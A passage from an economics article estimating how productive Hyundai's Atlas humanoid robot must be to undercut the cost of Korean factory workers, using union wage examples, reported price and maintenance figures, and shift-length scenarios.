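However, a robot doesn't need to be as productive as a person to be cheaper. The Hyundai union compared three workers paid 100 million won a year each with a robot that needs only maintenance after its purchase. The Asia Business Daily (2026) gives Atlas's estimated price as about 200 million won, and The Korea Times puts maintenance at up to 14 million won a year. With the purchase price spread over five years, the robot would cost up to about 54 million won a year, including maintenance.

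Atlas would have to be 54 per cent as productive as one of those workers to match their cost per unit of output if it worked a single eight-hour shift a day, or 22 per cent if it worked 20 hours. Adding one attendant on the same wage for every eight robots would raise the 20-hour threshold to 34 per cent, which is still near the bottom of Tam's range. These calculations exclude installation and use UBTech's figures because Hyundai has not published a productivity ratio for Atlas.

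A fall in the robot's price lowers the threshold further. Higher-paid workers are more exposed to a slow robot than lower-paid ones. The Hyundai union's example wage is roughly five times the Chinese labour cost assumed earlier, so a robot too slow to replace a box stacker in Liuzhou could already be fast enough to replace one in Ulsan.
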